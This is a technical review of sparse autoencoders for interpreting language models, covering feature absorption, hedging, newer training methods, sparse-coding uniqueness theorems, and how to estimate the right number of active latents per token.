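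Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, report an absorption rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK dictionary with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. They also followed one concept through dictionaries of different widths in a small model trained on children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names. In the dictionary with 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which each had their own latent.

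### When the general latent takes over

Pressure for sparsity can also remove specific latents. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out when this pays. (They too call it absorption, although here the general latent takes over from the specific ones.) Suppose an activation contains $k$ fruits at once. Each contributes a shared fruit direction of length one and a part of its own with squared length $\alpha^2$, and every active latent costs $\lambda$. A latent for each fruit reconstructs the activation perfectly at a cost of $\lambda k$. A single fruit latent costs $\lambda$ but loses what distinguishes the fruits, an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single latent is cheaper when

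$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

If $\alpha^2$ is 0.5, a single general latent gives a lower loss than the specific latents when the penalty per active latent, $\lambda$, exceeds 1 for two fruits or 0.75 for three. With one fruit, the general latent never gives a lower loss, because the specific latent incurs the same penalty and leaves no error.

This helps explain why spelling shows the opposite pattern. A token is only one word, so a latent for "short" can represent the word and its first letter together. Concepts that appear several at a time are more likely to lose their specific latents. The formula compares only two pure strategies, though, and a real dictionary can mix general and specific latents. When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on artificial data, the switch came within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionaries kept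 both kinds of latent.

### SAEs trained on another SAE's directions

If wide dictionaries contain combined latents, it should be possible to take some of them apart. Leask and colleagues tried this by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a first. The first SAE, trained on GPT-2 small, had 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 and used about four of them to rebuild each decoder direction.

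The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system broke down into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check that such breakdowns make sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

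The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size trained on GPT-2's activations. Replacing each part's direction with the closest one from such an SAE and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only a little worse. So the latents of a wide dictionary are, to a considerable extent, combinations of the latents of a narrow one.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary width gives what they call canonical units, a unique and complete set of units that cannot be broken down further. Small dictionaries miss concepts, and large ones contain latents that can be broken down further. The researchers suggest trying several widths and choosing one to suit the task.

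The evidence that dictionaries miss concepts is stronger than the evidence that their latents should be split into parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so it left much of a typical latent unexplained. A meta-SAE with a different width or sparsity might also give different parts. A model can represent that Einstein was German and a scientist and still have a separate feature for him. Because L0 stayed near 40, the results don't show whether wide dictionaries would contain fewer combinations if more latents could fire.

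### Blends in narrow dictionaries

A narrower dictionary has less room for absorption, but it has a different fault, called hedging. If two correlated features have only one latent between them, the latent can lower the reconstruction error by including some of each. (An L0 that is too low can cause similar blends even when both features have latents.)

In one experiment in *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues used a general feature that is on for 25% of inputs and a specific one that is on for a fifth of those and never otherwise. A single latent learned the general feature plus about a quarter as much of the specific one. Leaving out the SAE's offset, a short calculation gives nearly the same answer. If the latent tilts by an angle $t$ from the general feature towards the specific one, the average error is

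$$E(t) = 0.30 - \left(0.25\cos^2 t + 0.10 \sin t \cos t + 0.05 \sin^2 t\right)$$

This is smallest at about 13 degrees, where the specific component is 0.24 times the general one. The error falls from 0.050 to 0.038.

A stronger L1 penalty did not prevent the blending, because the blended latent fires no more often than the correct one. But when the second feature sometimes appeared by itself, the blend would have made the latent fire on extra inputs, and a strong enough penalty removed it, making the latent more accurate.

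| | Absorption | Hedging in a narrow dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Latents available | one for each feature | one for two features |
| What rewards it | sparsity | lower reconstruction error |
| Relation it needs | one feature implies the other | any correlation |
| Effect of more width | usually worse | milder |

On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it still occurred at 65,536. The researchers also added one latent to a trained dictionary of 8,192 and continued training. The new latent came to represent CSS, the code that sets the style of a web page. The existing latent that changed most was one for "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to CSS files. That latent had apparently been representing part of the CSS concept. Changing the width therefore tends to reduce one of these faults while worsening the other.

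### Remedies and their costs

Newer training methods are designed to keep general concepts without reducing the dictionary's width. The table compares each of three such methods with an ordinary TopK or BatchTopK SAE, except where noted.

| Method | Main benefit | Reconstruction | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka, L0 of 40 | absorption 0.05 instead of 0.49 | 70% of variance explained instead of 72% | about 50% more training time, more hedging |
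| Tree SAE, L0 of 32 to 80 | absorption and splitting close to Matryoshka's | better than TopK or Matryoshka | many dead latents |
| MetaSAE, L0 of 64 | fuzzing score 0.248 instead of 0.230 | squared error 9.3% higher | two more settings to tune |

Matryoshka SAEs require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by itself. Bussmann and colleagues used nested sets of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents and summed the five reconstruction errors. Suppose the first 2,048 latents include "starts with S" but not "short". If the S latent stayed off for the word "short", the smallest set would lose the spelling information, so training favors keeping it on. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka dictionary needed an average of one latent per letter, compared with three for BatchTopK.

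The disadvantage is that the smallest set behaves like a narrow dictionary and is therefore prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues noticed that hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. They gave the smaller sets less weight so that the two errors would partly cancel. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner set gave almost perfect latents. In Gemma-2-2B, giving each set about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved the splitting and probing scores. However, no single weighting can correct every latent.

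Matryoshka training does not make the dictionary unique either. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that useful features may still change between training runs or levels of sparsity. Bussmann and colleagues also tested dictionaries for models that play chess and Othello, where known concepts can be listed from the board, and found that Matryoshka SAEs were no better than other designs.

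*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the encoder. It assigns specific latents to general ones and lets a specific latent fire only when its general latent does. Each level must also improve the reconstruction from the levels above it. The firing rule prevents the S latent from being off while its "short" latent is on, but this requires two active latents. L0 therefore means something slightly different here, because a chain of four active latents may describe one narrow concept at four levels of detail.

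The rule does not guarantee that the hierarchy makes sense. In one dictionary, a latent for expressions of time such as "weekdays" fired weakly on some political words, so a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" met the firing condition to be its child. The time latent's direction aligned only weakly with the political concept, and Cao and colleagues use such weak alignment to identify false pairs, though some remain in their trained trees. In the same comparison, a Matching Pursuit SAE reconstructed best, as it had on the artificial data, but did much worse than TopK on absorption and splitting.

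Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, applies the idea of taking latents apart during training. A small second SAE repeatedly tries to rebuild the main SAE's directions from 1,800 parts, and the main SAE pays a penalty for each direction that is easy to rebuild:

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is a latent's direction, $\hat{d}_i$ is the second SAE's reconstruction of it, and $\sigma^2$ sets how close the reconstruction must be to incur a large penalty. The penalty is near 1 for a good reconstruction and near 0 for a poor one. It should discourage latents such as "blue square", which a second SAE could reconstruct from "blue" and "square".

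The main result is for GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents. In this version of fuzzing, a language model uses a latent's description to tell a real example from an altered one, and scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. The penalty raised the score from 0.230 to 0.248, a statistically clear but small increase, and only 51.6% of latents scored higher than their counterparts in the ordinary SAE. Using the penalized SAE's reconstructions raised GPT-2's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE. A stronger penalty made reconstruction much worse and made latents fire together more, although Levinson wanted them to fire together less.

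### High scores and the model's own concepts

Interpretability scores can easily miss the faults these methods address. Bussmann and colleagues found similar automated scores for Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs, although absorption differed greatly between them at an L0 of 40. When they used ten nested sets instead of five, absorption fell slightly further but the automated score got significantly worse. These comparisons are indirect, because the absorption rate concerns 26 letters and the automated score averages over a sample of 1,000 latents. But they give no reason to expect the score to detect absorption.

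The scoring method suggests why. A detection test for "starts with S" would reveal the missing word only if one of its random non-activating passages contained "short". If "short" were one token in 5,000, ten random passages of 32 tokens would include it only about 6% of the time. Even then, the test would record one wrong answer without identifying its cause.

Levinson's examples show that a blended latent can also score better than the latents that replace it. The ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", which covered both "too hot" and "me too" and scored 0.727. The MetaSAE separated the two meanings, but the new latents scored only 0.681 and 0.174. Across the four words Levinson presents in detail, six of the ten separated latents scored lower than the blended latent they replaced. The blended latent has an advantage because a description that names the word fits both meanings.

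A high average score at a low L0 therefore shows that people or language models can predict when the latents fire. It doesn't show that the model being studied uses those concepts, or that it lacks a concept whose latent doesn't fire. Lamsiyah and colleagues also treat the accuracy of a feature's description and the feature's role in the model's computation as claims that need separate evidence. Raising L0 should weaken the incentive to absorb and combine concepts, but that alone doesn't provide evidence of a feature's role in the computation.

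For "short", the evidence came from removing the S component of its latent. Researchers could test a "blue square" latent in a similar way, by removing only its blue component and checking whether the model's answers about colour change while its answers about shape stay the same. If so, the dictionary has combined two concepts that the model treats separately.

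## Whether a language model has a true number of active features, and how to find it

A dictionary whose latents combine or absorb features can use fewer latents on a token than the model has features there. If we knew the model's own count, we could set L0 to match it, which would remove much of the incentive to combine or absorb features. Nobody can read this count off a language model, but since before SAEs existed, mathematicians have studied the related question of how few directions must be active for an activation to determine which ones they are. Their work provides the only sparsity threshold in this subject that follows from a proof.

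### Unique codes in a known dictionary

Suppose someone already has the correct dictionary and wants to know which of its directions add up to a given activation. If two different sets of directions give the same sum, the activation alone can't settle the matter. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved in 2003 that this cannot happen when the number of active directions, $k$, satisfies

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

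Here $\mu$ is the dictionary's mutual coherence, which is the cosine between its two most similar directions, ignoring the sign. The proof is short:

1. Suppose two codes with $k$ active directions each give the same activation. Subtracting one from the other leaves at most $2k$ directions that cancel out completely.
2. Among these, take the direction with the largest coefficient. Each of the others can cancel at most a fraction $\mu$ of it, so it takes at least $1/\mu$ others to cancel all of it.
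3. Any set of directions that cancels out therefore has at least $1 + 1/\mu$ members. If $2k$ is smaller than that, no such set exists, and neither do the two codes.

The guarantee covers the most active directions when $\mu$ is as small as possible, but there is a limit to how far apart $M$ directions can be in $d$ dimensions, known as the Welch bound:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{M-d}{d\,(M-1)}}$$

The activation vectors of Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 entries, so a dictionary of 32,768 latents has a coherence of at least 0.0201, and the guarantee covers at most 25 active latents. Extending it to 200 would require a coherence below 0.0025. For a dictionary of this size, the vectors would then need about 27,000 entries, nearly one per latent.

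Actual dictionaries have a mutual coherence well above the Welch bound. If the 32,768 directions were random, the most similar pair would have a cosine of about 0.125, and the guarantee would cover only 4 active latents. The "blue square" and "blue circle" latents discussed earlier have a cosine of 0.5. Because mutual coherence depends only on the most similar pair, the guarantee for any dictionary containing these two covers only one active latent at a time, even if its other latents are much less similar.

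A code can still be unique above this threshold. Being below it is a sufficient condition in the theorem, though Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe it as a necessary one. A sharper condition uses the spark, the smallest number of directions in the dictionary that are linearly dependent, and guarantees uniqueness whenever $k$ is less than half the spark. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) calls this condition generally much stronger than the one based on coherence, but the spark is difficult to compute, according to *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012). The spark is at most one more than the number of dimensions. For Gemma-2-2B that maximum is 2,305, which would guarantee uniqueness for up to 1,152 active latents.

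Noise makes the upper part of that range less useful. *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (2010) proves that every code below half the spark is stable, meaning that a small enough error in the activation causes only a small error in the code. Earlier proofs of stability covered only codes below the coherence threshold. But a code with 1,152 active latents is unique only because 2,304 directions in 2,304 dimensions don't quite cancel out. A very small error could change such a code, and SAEs leave much larger ones.

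A unique code also isn't necessarily one that an SAE can find. An SAE's encoder compares the activation with every latent once and applies a threshold. If $k$ features are active and the strongest has strength $c_1$, interference can lower the reading of a feature that is present, or raise the reading of one that is absent, by up to about $k\mu c_1$. Setting a threshold that separates the two requires the weakest active feature, of strength $c_k$, to satisfy

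$$\frac{c_k}{c_1} > 2k\mu$$

approximately, a condition that Schnass (2014), in *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries*, describes as the classical one for this method. At the Welch bound it allows about 25 features of equal strength. If the weakest is one fifth as strong as the strongest, it allows about 5.

### The larger bound for typical codes

These thresholds are low because they assume the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. Usually the signs are mixed. The sum of $k$ terms of size $\mu$ with random signs is typically about $\sqrt{k}\,\mu$ instead of $k\mu$, so interference stays smaller than a feature's own strength as long as $k$ is below about $1/\mu^2$. At the Welch bound for the Gemma dictionary, this limit is about 2,500.

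An L0 of 200 therefore lies between a worst-case threshold of 25 and a typical-case threshold of 2,500. The theory doesn't guarantee that codes of this size are unique, but it also gives no reason to think they aren't.

The figure of 2,500 ignores constants, and they matter a great deal here. Schnass proves that, from noiseless activations with equally strong features, a learning method can approximately recover a dictionary if

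$$k \le \frac{1}{72\,\mu^2\,(\log a + \log\log a)}$$

where $a$ grows with the square of the dictionary's width. With 32,768 evenly spread directions, the factor beside $\mu^2$ comes to about 2,200, which reduces 2,500 to about 1. No doubt better proofs would raise this, but as it stands the theorem guarantees nothing useful for an SAE. *Convergence radius and sample complexity of ITKM algorithms for dictionary learning* (2015) gives a similar result in the form $1/(\mu^2 \log M)$, again up to a constant. Leaving the constant out gives 238, which is strikingly close to the value that experiments on Gemma suggest. The agreement is a coincidence, since the constant could be almost anything and the calculation assumes directions spread as evenly as possible.

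Schnass also ran small experiments, starting from the correct dictionary. In 16 dimensions, the method recovered the dictionary reliably with two active directions, but with three the errors soon grew as the strengths became less equal. In 8 dimensions, the same change occurred between one and two active directions. Both changes occurred as the number of active directions passed the uniqueness threshold, which is 2.5 for the first dictionary and 1.9 for the second. This match may be partly due to the dictionaries' special structure, which allows nearly identical activations to have quite different codes, but it is still a reason not to rely on $1/\mu^2$.

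Another weak point is Schnass's assumption of random signs, meaning that a feature's strength is as likely to be negative as positive. An SAE's activations are never negative, so interference can cancel only if some pairs of directions have positive cosines and others have negative ones. Related features that often occur together may well have mostly positive cosines, in which case the interference adds up faster than under the assumptions of the $1/\mu^2$ argument.

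Wu and Yu (2015), in *Local Identifiability of l_1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, come closest to giving a threshold below which training can find the correct dictionary and above which it generally can't. They study the method that minimises the sum of absolute activations while reconstructing the data exactly. If the average number of active directions is below a constant times $1/\mu^2$, the correct dictionary is a local minimum, so training that starts close enough will reach it. Above that order of magnitude, it generally isn't a local minimum. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite this result for dictionaries with more directions than dimensions, which include every SAE discussed here, but Wu and Yu prove it only for dictionaries with equal numbers of directions and dimensions.

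### Learning the dictionary as well

An SAE has to learn its directions and its codes from the same data, so a guarantee about codes in a known dictionary does not cover it. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, prove that the data can still determine the dictionary. If $2k$ is no larger than the number of dimensions, then for almost every choice of directions, only one dictionary allows every activation to have at most $k$ active directions, apart from changes to the order and scale of the directions. For Gemma-2-2B, $k$ can again be as large as 1,152. Garfinkle and Hillar extend the result to dictionaries chosen to minimise the average number of active directions, which is close to the aim of training an SAE with a low L0.

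However, their proof needs an enormous amount of data. The number of activations that they show to be sufficient is

$$N = M(k-1)\binom{M}{k} + M$$

For 32,768 directions with 25 active, that is nearly $4 \times 10^{93}$ examples. By comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained most of their SAEs for language models on 500 million tokens. The true requirement could be far smaller. For square dictionaries and randomly chosen combinations of features, Wu and Yu's result requires a number of examples proportional only to $M \log M$.

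The theorem also requires that, for each feature, the combinations in which it appears have no other feature in common, and this condition is harder to avoid. "Golden retriever" violates it if it is active only when "dog" is, because every combination that contains the first also contains the second. We then can't tell from the data whether "golden retriever" is a separate direction added to "dog" or a single direction that includes both, and the second version is sparser. Hierarchies like this cause feature absorption, so the theorem does not apply to features that SAEs are known to get wrong.

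| Result | What it covers | Active latents allowed, Gemma-2-2B size |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence threshold | codes, known dictionary | 25 at best |
| Half the spark | codes, known dictionary | up to 1,152 |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | learned dictionary, unlimited data, varied combinations | up to 1,152 |
| $1/\mu^2$ | typical codes, or a dictionary learned from a good start | 2,500 before constants |
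| Schnass, with constants | dictionary learned from a good start | about 1 |

All of these are upper limits on how many features can be active for recovery to be possible. They don't determine how many are active in a given model, which is the number needed to choose L0. If a model had 60 active features per token, it would be well below a limit of 1,152, but the right L0 would still be 60.

The thresholds also have no bearing on what people can understand, since they would be the same if every direction were random and meant nothing to anyone. And a reader may learn a lot from a code that is not mathematically unique. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise treat recovery of a specified structure and the quality of a feature's description as separate outcomes.

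### Doubts about a definite number

The theorems assume a finite list of directions, with a definite number active on each input, which may not be true of a language model.

One reason to doubt that a language model has a true number of active features is that it may have a long tail of rare ones. L0 is the sum of the features' frequencies, and whether that sum levels off as rarer features are added depends on how quickly the frequencies fall. Suppose the most common feature is active on 50% of tokens and the feature at rank $r$ on $50/\sqrt{r}$ percent. The combined L0 is then about 90 for the 8,192 most common features, 180 for the top 32,768, 361 for the top 131,072, and 1,023 for the top million or so. With these made-up figures, every fourfold increase in dictionary width roughly doubles the correct L0, and the model's own L0 depends on how many features it has in total. If the frequencies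 fell in proportion to $1/r^2$ instead, the most common features would account for nearly all of the total, and widening the dictionary would hardly change it. Nobody knows which case is closer to a real model.

Features may also have more than one dimension. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) cite evidence of circular representations in Mistral and Llama models and, in small recurrent networks, of "onion-like" features that no linear subspace contains. It is unclear how to count such features. If a model stored the time of day as a point on a circle, a dictionary with four latents at the quarter points would use two of them at most times of day. A dictionary with 24 latents, one for each hour, could use only the nearest one, with an error of at most 1.7%. The time of day would then usually add 2 to L0 in the first dictionary and 1 in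 the second. In *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) propose a way to choose the number of active features, but they accept that real language models may have no true breakdown into features.

To study what SAEs leave out, Engels and colleagues passed about 247,000 activations from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models through public SAEs and tried to predict the errors from the original activations with a linear formula. The formula explained 70 to 95% of the variation in the size of the error, and 15 to 72% of the error vector itself. One might expect the errors to look fairly random if they came only from rare features that the dictionary had missed. A larger SAE also tended to reconstruct badly the same tokens that a small SAE did.

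Unlike the rest of the error, the part that the formula could not predict stayed about the same size in the middle layers as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude at a fixed L0. An SAE trained on this part alone reconstructed it poorly and had less interpretable latents than one trained on the predictable part. Engels and colleagues suspect that the unpredictable part contains fewer undiscovered features. If so, an activation might consist of a sparse sum plus something denser, and a true L0 would describe only the sparse sum.

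This is weaker evidence against a true L0 than it seems, because Engels and colleagues analyzed how error changes with width using SAEs with an L0 near 60. If the model has about 200 active features, a dictionary that allows only 60 must omit many of them however wide it becomes, and that alone would make the error level off. They also found that the unpredictable part of the error shrinks as L0 rises. A better test of the objection would be to check whether that part still levels off with width at an L0 of 300 or more.

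### Similarity between decoder directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to look for the true L0 without knowing the features. Their measure is the average similarity between the directions in the decoder, which for a dictionary of $M$ latents is

$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. If L0 is wrong and many latents include some of the same feature, their directions become more alike. Suppose latents $i$ and $j$ should be perpendicular but include amounts $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of a third feature. The cosine between them is then $\gamma_i\gamma_j$ instead of 0. Taking absolute values means that negative amounts count as well. One can train SAEs at a range of L0 values and look for the lowest $c_{dec}$.

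On the artificial data with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, the measure was lowest at 11 across five random seeds, and it was also lowest there for JumpReLU SAEs. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, it was lowest near 7.6, the correct L0 for a dictionary that narrow.

The directions in a language model can't all be perpendicular, so there is a background level of similarity, which averages about 0.0166 for random directions in 2,304 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect systematic blending to stand out clearly from this background, but that depends on how much blending there is. If every latent included 0.3 of a shared feature, the average would rise to about 0.09, which would be obvious. With 0.1, it would rise only to about 0.0185.

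The measure barely changes when a fault affects few latents. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, and the overlap between "short" and "starts with S" caused by absorption changes just one of them. Even if 1% of latents shared a component of 0.3, their pairs would make up only one in 10,000. The measure detects faults that extend across almost the whole dictionary, as in the toy experiments at low L0.

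It also assumes that the correct dictionary has the least similar directions. This is true by design in the main toy data, where the features are perpendicular. But a language model might represent related things, such as two chemical elements, with similar directions, and an SAE could then lower $c_{dec}$ by moving away from those directions.

### Sweeps on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, with three random seeds at each L0. They trained both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, using a billion tokens instead of 500 million. They also used the 113-dataset benchmark to test how well 16 latents at a time could detect labelled concepts.

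| Model and layer | Design | Where similarity is lowest | Best concept detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 7 | BatchTopK | at a clear minimum | near 200 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 5 | BatchTopK | somewhere in a long, shallow stretch | near 200 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | near 200 | near the bend |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | JumpReLU | 250 to 300 | near the bend |

The "bend" is the point where the similarity curve starts to rise steeply as L0 falls. In the Llama layer and in layer 5 of Gemma, it occurs at an L0 of about 200.

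Decoder similarity and concept detection both get worse below an L0 of about 200, and this agreement is the best evidence that something real changes around that value. The two measures have little in common, because similarity depends only on the decoder, while detection depends on when latents fire and needs labelled data. If L0 only determined how many latents are visible, that would not explain why the decoder's directions also change.

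The evidence for 200 as an exact value is much weaker. In the toy data, the lowest point of the curve identified the true L0. In layer 5 of Gemma, the lowest point is elsewhere in the flat stretch, and the bend agrees with detection instead. Using the bend may be reasonable, but no toy experiment showed in advance that it was the right point to use. There is also no exact rule for where a gradual curve bends.

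Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that their measure is better at ruling out L0 values that are clearly wrong, especially low ones, than at finding the best one, and that it agrees imperfectly with detection at high L0. They recommend using it together with other tests. It could be most useful for SAEs on models of biology or chemistry, where there may be no labelled concepts to test.

They also tried to adjust L0 automatically during training. Every 100 steps, the procedure estimates whether the last change in L0 raised or lowered the similarity and moves L0 accordingly, with a slight bias towards lower values so that it can cross the flat stretch. L0 has to start too high and come down. The procedure worked very well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. It easily overshoots because the similarity curve is shallow near the correct L0 and the decoder takes many steps to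 respond to a change.

### Matching the length of the activation

Lee and colleagues' method, top-AFA, derives the number of active latents from each activation separately. It relies on Pythagoras's theorem. If an activation is a sum of perpendicular directions of length one, its squared length equals the sum of the squared strengths. An encoder can therefore keep adding latents until their strengths account for the length of the activation:

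1. Compute each latent's contribution, and sort the contributions from largest to smallest.
2. Add up their squares in that order.
3. Stop where the square root of the running total is closest to the activation's length.

For example, if the activation has length 5 and the contributions are 4, 3, 1 and 1, the cumulative lengths are 4, 5, 5.1 and 5.2, so two latents stay on. An extra loss term penalises the squared difference between the lengths of the code and the activation.

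Directions in a real dictionary overlap, so the lengths of the code and the activation can differ. Lee and colleagues prove a bound on this difference, but it is too loose to help at realistic sizes. For their GPT-2 dictionaries, with 12,288 latents in 768 dimensions, it guarantees only that the code's squared length is at least 1/430 of the activation's, with no upper limit. Counting only the active latents improves the bound, but it still gives an upper limit only when fewer than about 30 are active. This threshold is the same $1 + 1/\mu$ that appears in the proof of the uniqueness theorem. The lengths could be much closer in practice. If the overlaps had random signs, the squared lengths would typically differ by only about 5%.

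More seriously, length does not determine the number of active features. Fifty latents with a strength of 2 and 200 latents with a strength of 1 both have a squared length of 200. Lee and colleagues prove that the squared length approximates the number of active features when every active feature has a strength of 1, but SAE activations vary widely.

Their results for layer 6 of GPT-2 small illustrate this. The error is normalised squared error, and the weight applies to the extra loss term.

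| Method | L0 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.065 |
| TopK | 256 | 0.026 |
| TopK | 1,023 | 0.00017 |
| Top-AFA, weight 1/128 | 315 | 0.132 |
| Top-AFA, weight 1/64 | 1,110 | 0.029 |
| Top-AFA, weight 1/32 (default) | 2,037 | 0.00016 |
| Top-AFA, weight 1/16 | 2,344 | 0.00019 |

At the default weight, L0 is more than 2.5 times the number of entries in the activation vector, and layers 7 and 8 gave similar values of 2,067 and 2,104. An SAE with that many active latents can reconstruct almost anything, so the low error isn't evidence that the count is right. A TopK SAE reconstructs about as well with half as many active latents. Top-AFA is meant to remove the need to choose $k$, but the user has to choose the loss weight instead, because changing it by a factor of eight moves L0 from 315 to 2,344. At the weight that gives an L0 of 315, the error is twice that of a TopK SAE with 32 active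 latents.

### A penalty that leaves L0 where it is

In the JumpReLU experiments on toy data, L0 settled near the true value over a wide range of penalty weights. This plateau is a different kind of evidence, and it is informative because L0 could have kept changing with the penalty weight.

Under a simple penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, a latent stays on if its squared strength exceeds $\lambda$. Suppose each token has 11 features with strengths close to 1. Any penalty from just above zero to about 0.8 then keeps all 11. Now suppose the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A penalty of 0.01 keeps about 9.9 of them on average, a penalty of 0.1 keeps 7.5, and a penalty of 0.25 keeps 5.5. The count falls steadily and no value stands out. (The penalty that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used is a little different, because it charges less for weak activations than for strong ones.)

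A plateau in L0 for a language model would therefore be direct evidence that the model's features are either clearly on or clearly off, and the height of the plateau would estimate the true L0. A steady decline would support the objection that the number of active features depends on the threshold for counting a feature as active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report the plateau only for toy data. They have also trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B over a wide range of L0, so plotting L0 against penalty weight should need no new training.

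In those SAEs, the learned thresholds became more varied as L0 rose. The average threshold also rose, although one would expect it to fall so that more latents could fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the higher thresholds may compensate for a rise in the encoder's offsets. They take the growing variation as a sign that each latent is settling near its own cutoff. If so, individual latents might have plateaus even when the total does not.

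### What 200 might depend on

The three routes give very different answers.

| Route | Tested on | L0 | As a share of the vector's entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder similarity | Gemma-2-2B | about 200 to 300 | 9 to 13% |
| Decoder similarity | Llama-3.2-1B | about 200 | 10% |
| Top-AFA, default weight | GPT-2 small | about 2,040 to 2,100 | over 265% |
| JumpReLU plateau | toy data only | no estimate for a language model | |

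Nobody has applied all three methods to the same model, but differences between the models are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap, especially since GPT-2 small is the smallest of them. Top-AFA's count also varies with its loss weight and far exceeds the number at which reconstruction becomes trivial. The estimate from decoder similarity is clearly the more believable of the two for language models.

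That doesn't make it a property of the models. Every SAE in the Gemma and Llama sweeps had 32,768 latents, and the two models have activation vectors of similar size (2,304 and 2,048 entries). A value near 200 in both could reflect any of these shared conditions. The higher figure for JumpReLU suggests that the training method has some effect too. Several experiments could separate the possibilities:

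- **Width.** Repeat the sweep with 8,192, 131,072 and 524,288 latents. If the model has a definite count, the bend should move up at first, as wider dictionaries capture more features, and then stop. If it keeps rising, the count belongs to the dictionary.
- **Vector size.** Run the same sweep on models with smaller and larger activation vectors. A bend that always falls near 9% of the entries would point to geometry. It would be at about 70 in GPT-2 small and 320 in Gemma-2-9B, whose vectors have 3,584 entries.
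- **Training data.** Train on two general collections of text, then on computer code. The general collections should agree closely. Code could reasonably give a different value, since the true L0 is an average over whatever text the model reads.
- **Training method.** Compare designs at equal width, and train some SAEs several times longer. The bend should stay in place, and latents from different random seeds should match each other best near it.
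- **Random weights.** Run the sweep on a copy of Gemma with randomised weights. If the bend is still at 200, it has little to do with what the model learned.
- **Planted features.** Add artificial features to Gemma's real activations, with an average of 200 active per token, and widen the dictionary to make room for them. A measure that counts features should then bend near 400.

The planted features would be the most direct check, because they test the measure on real activations and we know in advance how large the change should be. Plain artificial data would be a sensible first step. The benchmark with 16,384 overlapping features has a true L0 of 34 and is much closer to a language model than the 50-feature data. If the bend for a full-width dictionary were far from 34, we would have reason to distrust the figure of 200.

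## Whether a person can read a token explained by hundreds of latents

If 200 latents per token did turn out to be the right number for Gemma-2-2B, a person would have to read 200 descriptions to learn what the model represents at one token. At ten words each, that is 2,000 words, or about eight minutes of reading. A 64-token passage would take 128,000 words, the length of a long novel, and hardly anyone would finish reading them even if every description were accurate.

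The reader also has to work out what the latents mean together, and 200 latents form 19,900 pairs, compared with 1,225 for 50. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that an explanation is readable only if this step is trivial. They call the condition independent additivity, meaning that explaining several latents together should amount to explaining each one and putting the results side by side, as "big", "blue" and "ball" make "big blue ball". The forum version of the paper adds that people can't keep track of arbitrary interactions because they can hold only a few concepts in working memory. An SAE's decoder meets the condition for activations, because it only adds directions, but the latents' meanings may not add up as simply. For example, the two Arabic latents mislead a reader who looks at only one of them.

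### Counting the bits in an explanation

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing a dictionary by description length instead of L0. Suppose we want to send activations to someone who already has the dictionary. For each token we send the names of the active latents and their strengths, and the best dictionary is the one that needs the fewest bits to reach a given accuracy. If each strength takes $B$ bits, the message for one token needs at most about

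$$L0 \times (B + \log_2 M)$$

bits, where $M$ is the width. This is an upper limit because it pays for the order of the names, which doesn't matter. Without the order, naming $k$ latents out of $M$ takes $\log_2 \binom{M}{k}$ bits. The table uses that count for a width of 32,768, with 7 bits for each strength.

| Active latents | Bits for names | Bits for strengths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 540 | 350 | about 890 |
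| 200 | about 1,750 | 1,400 | about 3,150 |

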